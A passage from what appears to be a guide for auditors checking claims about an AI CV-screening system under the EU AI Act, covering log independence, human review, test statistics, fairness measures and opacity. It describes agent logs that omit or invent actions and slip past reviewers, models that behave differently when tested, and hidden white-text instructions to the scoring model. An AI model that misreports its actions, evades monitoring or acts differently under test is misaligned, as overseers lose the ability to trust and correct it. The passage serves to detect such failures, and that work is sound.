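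For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A person may have approved the email, and the approval may have been lost with the log, so whether this email was also a violation is undecidable. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

The agent's log carries a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth. This does not prove a violation, because the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and a person may have sent the fourth from that account. Alternatively, the agent may have sent it by a route it does not log, or its log may have lost the entry. The verdict for the fourth email stays undecidable until another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway,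 shows who sent it.

### Why support needs a record from someone else

Suppose an agent sends two emails in March, both with approval, and logs them. Its log would be identical if it had also sent a third email without approval and not logged it. An auditor who reads only that log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases on the claim that every email had approval. "Supported" would be wrong if the third email was sent and "contradicted" would be wrong if it was not, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

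Zhao and colleagues prove this formally, and the result holds however carefully the auditor reads. If an unrecorded violation could have happened without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence, because a single violation established by the records shows that the claim is false, whatever else happened that month.

The proof relies on several assumptions, and a real company may not meet all of them:

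- *The audited party may omit actions but never invents them.* Without this, an entry in its log could be fiction. For the press email, the gateway shows that the email left the firm, but the agent's log shows that the agent sent it, so the contradiction partly depends on this assumption.
- *Independent writers record accurately what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records.* If the team that runs the agent also administers the mail gateway, matching the two logs proves little.
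- *An approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.* This fails when recruiters share a password.

Even if all of these hold, the auditor can support a claim about every email only if no email can bypass the gateway.

Whether a record is independent also depends on who is being audited. The IT department's mail log is independent of the recruitment department, which is enough for an internal auditor examining recruitment. But a regulator investigating the whole company would have reason to treat both departments' logs as the company's own account.

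Vendors sometimes offer "tamper-proof" logs, which help detect later editing but don't show that every action was logged. Many of these logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain unless they recalculate every later hash, and an outside party that saved the latest hash before the change can detect even that. A digital signature adds evidence of whose key signed the entries. But if an agent sends four emails and logs three, its software will chain and sign those three entries, and the log will pass every check despite the missing email.

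In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent. They then made the log leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and include an invented sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

### Who writes the logs of real agents?

A harness is the program that runs an agent. It passes messages to the language model, carries out the actions the model requests, and writes the log. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen harnesses and similar frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept such a record, though three kept a log that they wrote themselves and added to without changing old entries.

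Language models examined the sixteen systems, quoting the file and line for each verdict, and found no such record in any of them. A model from another company also found none. Human annotators re-judged a sample of verdicts from the same exercise, but none of the verdicts about this record. Most of the sixteen are coding tools with public source code. A commercial recruitment product could keep better records, but an auditor has no reason to assume so.

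Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one action at a time. When the model requests three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 SWE-agent logs were missing requests that the model had made. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

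The main experiment tested whether a careful reader could make up for this. Five harnesses ran fourteen programming tasks, and three language models then read the logs and answered questions about what had happened. The models identified the fault the agent was dealing with in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code.

Detecting false logs went much worse. Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and removed, changed or invented one item in each, in a way meant to be hard to spot. They also kept an independent ledger outside the harness, which recorded the traffic between harness and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. They used fixed rules to compare this ledger with other logs, item by item and in both directions.

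| Who or what checked | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Gemini's 85% overstates its reliability, because it also flagged two in five of the honest logs. The last row isn't directly comparable with the readers' results, because it comes from a later set of runs, for which Dai and colleagues had fixed the rules in advance. On another new set, the rules caught 109 of 115 alterations, but their false-alarm rate is harder to judge. They wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs with the exceptions named beforehand, and only one with exceptions that the researchers wrote partly after seeing the logs.

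The language models reading the logs found omissions especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, and DeepSeek doubted more honest logs than incomplete ones. A more capable model might catch more rewritten entries, but it cannot read a missing one. On the first set of runs, the models also overestimated the share with support beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a language model to review a log should therefore not rely on the model's assessment of how well the log is corroborated.

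A second record helps only if it is made at a point the tampering doesn't reach. In one test, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test result into a passing one before either the model or the log received it, so the ledger of model traffic also contained the false result. The record of programs that had run still held the true outcome, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The ledger also depends on an honest operator, though in one set of runs the model vendor's own copies of all 708 calls matched it. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and ran under a single operator, so it is not yet known how well the comparison works over months of business use.

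### What the Act requires of logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the vendor's monitoring of its product after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, not for other high-risk systems such as CV screening. Biometric identification logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

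Article 12 does not require a log of "all events" or say who should write the log. Article 26(6) and Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) include duties to keep logs, but neither requires keeping a second record or comparing the log with one. The European Parliament and Council did not change the wording of Article 12 in the 2026 amendment.

Technical standards should eventually supply more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026, and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international standard provides common requirements and an information model for logging. The European draft, which CEN-CENELEC wrote mainly for providers, has clauses on choosing which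 events to log, reviewing that choice over time, protecting the logs and describing them in the instructions for use. None of its clause headings mentions checking the log against an independent record, although the clause on log protection could still require it. Both were still unfinished when Zhao and colleagues checked in September.

For now, the most useful criterion is probably the vendor's list of logged events. If the instructions for use do not include this list, the employer should ask for it in the contract.

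### "The logs record all events"

An auditor cannot test management's claim as written, because nobody has defined what counts as an event. A testable version might be that every application sent to the screening system through the careers website in March 2028 has a log entry with the time, the score and the suggestion. The policy is the vendor's list of logged events, and the vendor's software writes the log, so the auditor needs an independent record. The auditor can use the careers website's own list of applications, provided that the IT department or an unrelated company runs the website.

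Suppose the website passed on 2,000 applications and the log contains 1,960. The auditor looks into the 40 missing applications. Some may be duplicates that the screening system never processed, and recruiters may have handled others by hand. If the auditor finds that a recruiter received a score for even one of them, the system must have processed it without keeping the entry, which contradicts the claim. If the auditor cannot find out what happened to the 40, the claim is undecidable.

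If all 2,000 match and every entry has the required fields, the claim is supported, but only for applications made through the website. A CV that a recruiter uploads from an email never passes through the website, so it could be missing from both records. If the screening vendor also supplies the careers website, as is common with recruitment software, the vendor's software may produce both records. The auditor would then need another source, such as the confirmation emails in the company's mail gateway.

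None of this covers events inside the vendor's system. The software may send a CV to the language model, receive an unusable answer and try again. The employer's own records would be the same whether or not the vendor logged the first attempt. The company that runs the language model may have its own record of each call, but the employer has no contract with that company. The vendor could retrieve those records and compare them with its log, as Dai and colleagues did. Unless it does so and shares the result, the employer cannot verify a claim that the log covers every internal step.

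A second record also duplicates applicants' personal data, so it should contain only what the comparison needs, usually an application number, a time and an outcome. The employer should delete it on the same schedule as the log.

### "A person reviews every rejection"

The auditor can test this claim by checking whether a named recruiter opened the CV and recorded a decision before the rejection went out. To find the rejections, the auditor should start with the rejection emails in the mail gateway, which is outside the screening system. Applicants who never hear back will not appear there, so the auditor also needs the website's list of applications and a rule for when to count an applicant as rejected, such as after eight weeks without an invitation.

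This outside list matters because the screening system may determine which applicants the recruiters see. If it shows them the fifty top-ranked candidates and puts the rest on a second page, most applicants are rejected without anyone looking at them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, likewise argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are.

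Each recorded decision has to name the applicant. A recruiter who clicks "reject everyone below 40 points" may reject 300 people at once, and under the policy above that click contradicts the claim, because nobody opened the CVs. Zhao and colleagues see some merit in batch approval, since confirming every action individually may encourage people to approve without looking. Batch approval makes sense for several documents going to the same recipient, but it works less well for 300 applicants with different careers.

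The auditor also has to confirm that recruiters made the recorded decisions. Some software accepts a suggestion automatically after a set time and may record the result under the recruiter's name. To rule this out, the auditor can submit a test application, ask everyone not to act on it, and check what appears in the log.

If every rejection matches a decision that passes these checks, the records support the restated claim. However, they prove only that someone signed in under a recruiter's account, opened a page and clicked a button. They do not show that the recruiter read the CV, understood the score or would have noticed a mistake.

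#### Did the recruiters use their own judgment?

The Act recognises this problem in Article 14, which requires that the system enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this tendency in the law. But a vendor could meet its duty under Article 14 with clear warnings and a well-designed screen, and the recruiters could still approve everything.

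The evidence on how often people show automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

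Experience does not necessarily make recruiters careful reviewers of AI output. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given a better AI, an effect called "falling asleep at the wheel". Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they review. In an experiment reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks. If a survey asked recruiters whether they review carefully, they would probably say yes whether or not they do.

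Better evidence comes from what recruiters do, starting with how often they override the system. If 4% of its suggested rejections are wrong, 1,000 of them should include about 40 errors, and a team that reversed none would need to explain why. Even attentive recruiters will miss a few, because some wrong rejections look right on paper. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI in software development, holds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is a bit too strong, because with a 4% error rate, a recruiter who handles only 20 suggestions has a 44% chance of seeing no errors (0.96²⁰).

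To interpret an override rate, the auditor needs an estimate of the system's error rate, which has to come from testing. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measures automation bias in parole decisions by how often participants agreed with the AI. That measure has the same problem, because a careful reviewer also agrees with the AI when it is right. Recruiters who know their overrides are being counted may reverse a few suggestions for show, so the auditor should read a sample of the reversals.

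Auditors can learn more from override rates where the system has a known weakness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an applicant-assessment system that makes more transcription errors for certain applicants. In those cases, overseers can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant themselves. If the CV-screening vendor warns that its product handles career breaks badly, recruiters should override it more often for applicants who have had them. If they don't, they are probably not acting on the warning.

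Auditors can easily get review times from the logs. A recruiter who recorded 300 decisions in an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read a CV. Long times are weaker evidence, since the recruiter may have left the page open while doing something else. Short times may also be management's fault. Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support", which presumably includes enough time to do the job.

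Planted errors provide the most direct evidence. The auditor adds fictitious applications with strong CVs and wrongly low scores to the queue, then counts how many the recruiters catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes that companies using AI to review the work of AI agents measure the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. If recruiters catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, which are often more obvious than real ones. The employer will also need the vendor's help to display a false score, and in some countries may have to consult the works council first.

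For a random selection of applicants, the employer can also hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends recording a judgment before revealing the machine's. Suppose recruiters reject 60% of low-scoring applicants when they cannot see the score and 95% when they can. The score is then changing many of their decisions, so the human review is less independent than the approval log suggests. The comparison does not show which decisions are better.

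*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. It recommends checking whether reviewers could change the outcome. In the example, the auditor can trace a few suggestions that recruiters reversed and see whether those applicants were invited. If the reversals had no effect, the recruiters provided no real oversight, even if they read every CV.

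Records can contradict a claim that recruiters weigh each CV, but they cannot fully support it. A decision recorded two seconds after a recruiter opened a four-page CV contradicts the claim, while a recruiter who spends two minutes on a page may be thinking about something else. The auditor should tell the board that records cannot establish whether recruiters were thinking about the CVs, and report the override rate, the review times and the number of planted errors that recruiters caught.

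## What does testing reveal, and how much does a clean test prove?

Records can show whether recruiters followed the rules for using the CV-screening system, but not whether its scores are accurate. An auditor can't even interpret the recruiters' override rate without knowing how often the system is wrong, so somebody has to run CVs through it and check the results.

### Examining the process and measuring the output

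Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors, distinguishes "qualitative" testing, which examines the process around an AI system, from "quantitative" testing, which measures its output. The article applies both to a fictional credit-scoring app. For fairness, the auditor checks for a company policy on bias and compares approval rates across groups. For reliability, the auditor reads the monitoring logs and reruns old applications to see whether the scores change.

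Rerunning old applications is harder with a language model. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) note in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. They would therefore call a test reproducible if the measured properties stay stable, even if individual outputs vary. For the CV-screening system, an auditor could run 200 CVs five times each and count how many get different suggestions across runs. If 6% of these applicants get an invitation in some runs and a rejection in others, the board should know. Consistent results don't prove that the system is accurate, though, because it can make the same mistake every time.

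Compact also recommends that audit reports separate procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as testing outputs, from those that support limited assurance, such as reviewing controls and documents. This division is too simple, because the level of assurance depends on the claim and on how much evidence there is for it. A complete set of approval records can give reasonable assurance that a manager approved every AI system, but a test on 20 CVs cannot give reasonable assurance that a system is accurate.

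### An emotion recogniser that passed

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) shows what testing can add to documents. The researchers assessed software that recognises emotions from faces, a high-risk use under Annex III. The software is part of RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's expression, captured by a webcam. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and has six dimensions, of which they covered reliability and fairness.

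The original software was no longer in development, so it was rebuilt from its documentation. The rebuilt version classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. Its documented accuracy was about 54%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Testing then showed that the model was barely more confident than if it had been guessing. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the emotion it chooses. With four emotions to choose from, that probability is at least 25%, and the model averaged about 27%. The researchers also calculated entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities (−Σ p ln p). Entropy is zero if one emotion gets 100% and reaches its maximum of ln 4, about 1.386, if each gets 25%. The model's entropy was 1.38. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the model was not dependable for classification.

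This conclusion may go too far, because the model's design could explain the flat probabilities. The researchers trained it with cosine proximity loss, which depends on the proportions between the four outputs but not on their size. For an angry face, an output of 0.1 for anger gets the same perfect score as an output of 10, as long as the other three outputs are 0. The model's last layer (a ReLU) only replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs are not probabilities. The usual way to convert them is a formula called softmax, whose results do depend on size. It turns the first set of outputs into 27% confidence in anger and the second into more than 99.9%. If the researchers used softmax, multiplying every output by 100 would have made the model look far more certain without changing any of its answers.

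The test supports the narrower finding that the model's confidence was useless as a warning sign, which the accuracy figure could not have revealed. A company that planned to send uncertain cases to a person would have had to send nearly every case. But the test does not show that the model was wrong more often than its documented accuracy implied.

The finding about the training images is stronger. The images came without information on age, gender or race, so nobody could have checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups. The researchers added this information using software that estimates it from the face, and found that the images showed mostly white people and few people who were very young or old.

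Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, with an additional set of images and a training method better suited to producing probabilities.

| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 45.61% |

The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so some of the improvement may be due to easier images. The researchers also count the higher confidence as an improvement, but the new model is about 10 percentage points more confident than it is accurate, while the old one was less confident than it was accurate. Overconfidence is usually more dangerous, because a person who sees a confident answer has less reason to check it. Calibration would be a better criterion. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers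 given with 80% confidence are right.

The improved version passed on both reliability and fairness. The pass mark for overall accuracy was 60%, and the model fell far below that for people aged 70 and over. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces and 62% for African-American ones, and the researchers judged the largest gap between racial groups, 7.85 points, to be acceptable. They did not fix the age gap because they could not find more images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They add that the gap would have to be closed before certification for other uses.

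That decision is defensible for an art installation, and the researchers disclosed it. Still, the same people built the model, set the pass mark and did the assessment. If they had required 60% for every age group, the model would have failed on the same results. An auditor whose vendor reports that its product "passed a fairness test" should ask who set the pass mark, whether they set it before seeing the results, and whether it applied to each group.

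### What does a test without failures prove?

Suppose the vendor ran its system on 300 CVs and found no errors. If the true error rate is p, the system has a probability of 1 − p of getting one CV right, and of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting n independent CVs right. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

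| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 4,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 trials can rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. An employer that makes 100,000 decisions could therefore still make 1,000 errors.

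One error in 300 CVs raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the vendor fixes that error and reruns the same 300 CVs, a clean result does not bring the bound back to 1%, because the vendor has adjusted the system to those CVs. Returning to 1% requires a clean result on 300 new CVs.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the cases the system handles in use, and that somebody knows the right answer for each.

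A clean test proves less when its cases aren't independent. A vendor might produce 300 test CVs by changing the names and dates in ten templates. A system that handles one version of a template correctly will probably handle the other 29 correctly too, so the test is closer to ten trials than 300. With ten clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. Running the same CV many times measures only how much the result varies between runs.

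**Realistic cases.** *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist, developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for providers that build recruitment systems on someone else's language model. Its 488 questions ask, among other things, which file formats and languages the system supports and whether the test data represent real use. An auditor can compare the answers with the employer's own applicants. A clean test on English CVs in a standard template is weak evidence that the system handles scanned Polish CVs well. In the emotion-recognition study, accuracy fell to about 55% on blurred images but stayed above 66% for every other change the researchers tried.

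The best test set is usually a random sample of the employer's own recent applications. Even this may miss rare or deliberate failures, such as when an applicant hides an instruction in white text telling the language model to give a high score. Bisconti and Galisai therefore call for families of tests, including deliberate attacks. An attack can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, which a random sample can estimate for ordinary failures. Test results also become less reliable as the system changes, and some models can detect a test and behave differently during it.

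**A known right answer** is easy to establish if the auditor plants a CV that lacks a licence the job legally requires. For most real applicants, this is the hardest of the three assumptions to meet.

### Small groups

A large test can still include very few people from a particular group. If only 15 of the 300 CVs belong to applicants over 60, a clean result is consistent with an error rate of up to 18% in that group.

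The same problem affects the selection rate, the share of applicants the system suggests inviting. Suppose it suggests inviting 10 of 50 applicants from a minority group, or 20%. The standard error of a rate p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 5.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 11 points either way, so the system's underlying selection rate for this group could be from 9% to 31%.

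Suppose the system invites only 6 of the 50 minority applicants, or 12%, compared with 20% of the 950 other applicants. The gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the system may treat the groups equally, or the true gap may be twice as large. A vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", but the auditor should not accept this as evidence of equal treatment. To measure a 20% selection rate to within 2 points, the vendor would need about 1,500 minority applicants.

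Combining many vacancies gives a larger sample but can create a false difference between men and women. If women apply more often for the posts with the most competition, the system will invite a smaller share of women overall even if it invites men and women at the same rate for each post. The auditor should compare applicants for similar posts.

Checking many groups leads to false alarms. If a system treats everyone equally and an auditor runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The auditor should decide which groups to compare before looking at the data, and confirm any surprising gap on new applicants.

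### "The system is accurate"

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, but it sets no pass mark. The Commission's *Recital 74* page relates appropriate accuracy to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The provider chooses its own test criteria. According to the Commission's *Article 9* page, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

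Standards may not supply the missing number either. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A separate European standard on accuracy became a CEN-CENELEC project only in August 2026. Bisconti and Galisai argue that no general standard could set a meaningful threshold, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave the numbers to standards for particular sectors. This makes sense, but until such a standard exists for recruitment, the employer has to decide how many errors it will accept.

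The employer should at least receive an accuracy figure to start from. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the system's expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it.

A single accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. A system that rejects everyone is 90% accurate. Another system recommends inviting 100 people, of whom 60 are suitable. It wrongly recommends 40 people and wrongly rejects 40, so it is 92% accurate but rejects 40% of the suitable applicants. The auditor should ask for the numbers of wrong recommendations and wrong rejections separately.

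The figure also depends on who decided which applicants were suitable. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how they chose the "target labels" (the answers counted as correct) and what expertise the people who assigned them had. If the labels are recruiters' past decisions, 95% accuracy means that the system agrees with those recruiters 95% of the time, including when they were wrong.

#### Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done

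The employer eventually learns whether the people it hired are good at the job, but not whether the people it rejected would have been. It can therefore discover wrong invitations but hardly any wrong rejections, which are the errors that harm applicants. More data from normal use will not solve this, because the rejected applicants never did the job.

The employer could interview a random sample of the applicants the system would have rejected. If 8 of 200 do well enough to receive an offer, about 4% of the rejections were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. In 10,000 rejections, that would be 200 to 800 suitable people. However, an interview only predicts how someone would do the job, and 200 extra interviews are expensive.

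A cheaper option is to have two experienced recruiters each judge a sample of CVs against the written job requirements, without seeing the score. The auditor should also record how often they disagree. If they disagree about one CV in five, there is often no clear right answer, and a claim of 98% accuracy on such CVs means little.

With this method, the auditor can test a narrower claim, for example that the system's suggestion matches the recruiters' agreed judgment for at least 90% of last quarter's applicants for sales posts. The employer fixes the 90% in advance. On a random sample of 300 applicants, the verdict would depend on the number of matches:

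| Matches | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 | 95% | 92% to 97% | Supported |
| 276 | 92% | 88% to 95% | Undecidable |
| 255 | 85% | 81% to 89% | Contradicted |

The middle row would look like a pass to anyone who read only the rate. Unlike a missing log, this uncertainty can be resolved with more work, because a larger sample would narrow the interval. The original claim that the system is accurate still cannot be decided if "accurate" means that it picks the people who would do the job best.

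### "It does not discriminate"

An auditor can begin without sensitive data by submitting pairs of CVs that differ in only one detail. Punzi and colleagues list simulated applicant profiles as possible evidence of bias, along with tests that remove an item from a CV to see how the score changes.

Suppose the auditor submits 500 pairs of CVs, with a typically Dutch name on one and a typically Turkish name on the other. The system makes the same suggestion for both applicants in 450 pairs. In 40, it suggests inviting only the applicant with the Dutch name, and in 10, only the one with the Turkish name. Random variation between runs would produce some mismatches, but about equally in both directions. A split as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, so this result contradicts the claim that the name makes no difference.

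A clean result proves less. If all 500 pairs matched, the upper bound on the mismatch rate would be 0.6%, but that bound would cover only name changes on CVs like these. The system could still disadvantage women by marking down career breaks, or an ethnic minority by marking down certain schools. To find such effects, the auditor has to compare how real groups of applicants fare.

#### Which measure of fairness?

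There are several ways to make that comparison. A technical report on bias in AI by the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) covers four of them by name:

- Demographic parity: the system selects the same share of each group.
- Equality of opportunity: it selects the same share of the suitable people in each group.
- Predictive equality: it selects the same share of the unsuitable people in each group.
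- Equalized odds: it meets both of the previous two conditions.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable for a post, as are 20 of 100 in group B. A system that invites exactly the suitable people meets equalized odds, but it invites 50% of group A and 20% of group B. To invite 35% of each group, it would have to reject 15 suitable people from group A and invite 15 unsuitable people from group B.

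A better system would not remove the conflict. Let q be the share of a group that is suitable, t the share of suitable people that the system selects, and f the share of unsuitable people that it selects. The group's selection rate is then qt + (1 − q)f. If t and f are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by

(q_A − q_B) × (t − f)

If a system has the same false positive and false negative rates for two groups, it will select both groups at the same rate only if they have the same share of suitable people, or if it selects suitable and unsuitable people equally often, which makes it useless. The same product can therefore often look fair on a measure chosen by its vendor and unfair on one chosen by a critic.

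Demographic parity is the easiest to audit because the auditor doesn't need to know which candidates were suitable. The other three do require this, so missing outcomes limit them, and if past recruiters underrated one group, labels based on their decisions will hide the bias. But unequal selection rates do not prove unlawful discrimination, since EU law may allow a requirement that disadvantages one group if the employer can justify it. The auditor can report the difference in selection rates, but lawyers have to judge whether the requirement is justified.

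A draft European standard on bias, listed for November 2026, may help with definitions. It covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. According to its summary, this includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification", so CEN-CENELEC seems to leave companies some say in what counts as a problem.

#### Finding out who belongs to which group

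Employers usually know an applicant's age and sex, or can work them out from the application, but most do not know an applicant's ethnic origin, religion, disability or sexual orientation. EU data protection law treats these last four as special categories of personal data and prohibits companies from processing them unless an exception applies.

The original Act contained such an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council extended it to deployers because the way a deployer uses a system can also cause bias. They wanted it to apply before the high-risk duties so that providers could prepare. The amended text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, does not require deployers to look for bias. An employer that never checks therefore does not breach this article, although it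 may breach discrimination law if the system is biased.

Article 4a sets strict conditions, and several of them affect how an auditor can work:

- *Other data would not be enough.* The employer may use special categories only if it cannot detect the bias effectively with synthetic or anonymised data. It should therefore try paired CVs first and keep the results, which help to show why it needed more.
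- *No other party may have access.* The employer apparently cannot send applicants' ethnic origin to the vendor for analysis, and the vendor cannot pool such data from many customers to get a larger sample. Internal auditors work for the employer, but they still need authorisation to see the data.
- *The employer must delete the data* once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An auditor who arrives a year later cannot repeat the calculation. It is better to be present when the analysts run it, and to keep the totals for each group if these are large enough not to identify anyone.
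- *The employer must record its reasons* for needing the data. The auditor can check this like any other control.

Even with a legal basis for using data on ethnic origin, the employer still has to obtain it. It can ask applicants to state their origin voluntarily, but many will decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. It could instead estimate origin from names, as Autischer and colleagues estimated race from faces, but misclassifying people makes real gaps look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 20% of each is assigned to the wrong one, a true gap of 10 points would appear as a gap of 6. The estimates would probably also count as special-category data.

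#### A claim that the auditor can test

Comparing men and women avoids most of these difficulties. Management could claim that, for sales posts, the system suggests inviting women and men at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. Suppose it suggested inviting 18% of 2,000 women and 20% of 2,000 men last year. The gap is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The upper end is about 4.4 points, which is below 5, so the result supports the claim.

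The margin of error matters because the claim is about how the system treats such applicants in general. If management claimed only that last year's gap was below 5 points, the auditor could count every applicant and get an exact answer. In either case, the result covers only differences by sex among applicants for sales posts, so the board learns nothing from it about ethnic origin or disability.

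The auditor should repeat the comparison for the recruiters' final decisions, because recruiters may correct a gap in the system's suggestions or make it worse, and testing the software alone would not show either effect.

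## What does a model's opacity keep from an auditor?

Tests can show how often the CV-screening system makes mistakes and whether changing an applicant's name affects its suggestions, but not why it rejected a particular applicant. The product prints a reason beside each score, such as "limited sales experience", and management claims that these are the true reasons. To check this, the auditor has to find out what produced the score.

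### Secrecy, skill and complexity

*How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning: companies and governments keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical skill to understand them, and the systems are too complex for people to follow.

A contract can require the vendor to disclose information it keeps secret, such as the prompt, the written scoring instructions it sends to the language model with each CV. The prompt may be two pages of ordinary English. If it included an instruction to deduct points for gaps in employment, an auditor could find that by reading it, but would still need tests to find out how the model applies the instruction.

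An audit department that lacks technical skills could hire an IT specialist or bring in an outside firm for a few weeks. It should decide which skills it needs, though, because someone who can analyse a log may not be able to analyse the inside of a language model.

Nobody can yet fully remove the opacity that comes from a model's complexity. A language model calculates its output from billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training rather than written by a person. An engineer at the company that developed the model could look up every parameter and still be unable to say why the model gave a CV a score of 46. Researchers can identify and change some of the signals inside a model, but they cannot give a complete account of a decision.

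Vendors sometimes call their product a "black box" because they don't want to share the prompt. The auditor should therefore ask what the vendor cannot explain and what it has chosen not to disclose.

An auditor can check many claims, such as those about error rates and selection rates, without knowing how the system calculates a score. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for independent assessment "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". Opacity is a bigger problem when the auditor has to check why the system produced an output, or find failures that no test happens to trigger.

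### What each kind of access can establish

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. Development records, such as the training data, source code and results of internal tests, are a separate kind of evidence.

| Access | What it could establish about the CV-screening system | What would remain open |
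|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether changing a detail of a CV changes the score | Which part of the product caused the change, and what happens with untested CVs |
| White-box | Whether an internal signal, such as one for gender, affects the score | Whether signals that nobody looked for also matter |
| Development records | Which data and tests the developer used, and which problems it found | Whether the finished system behaves as the records describe |

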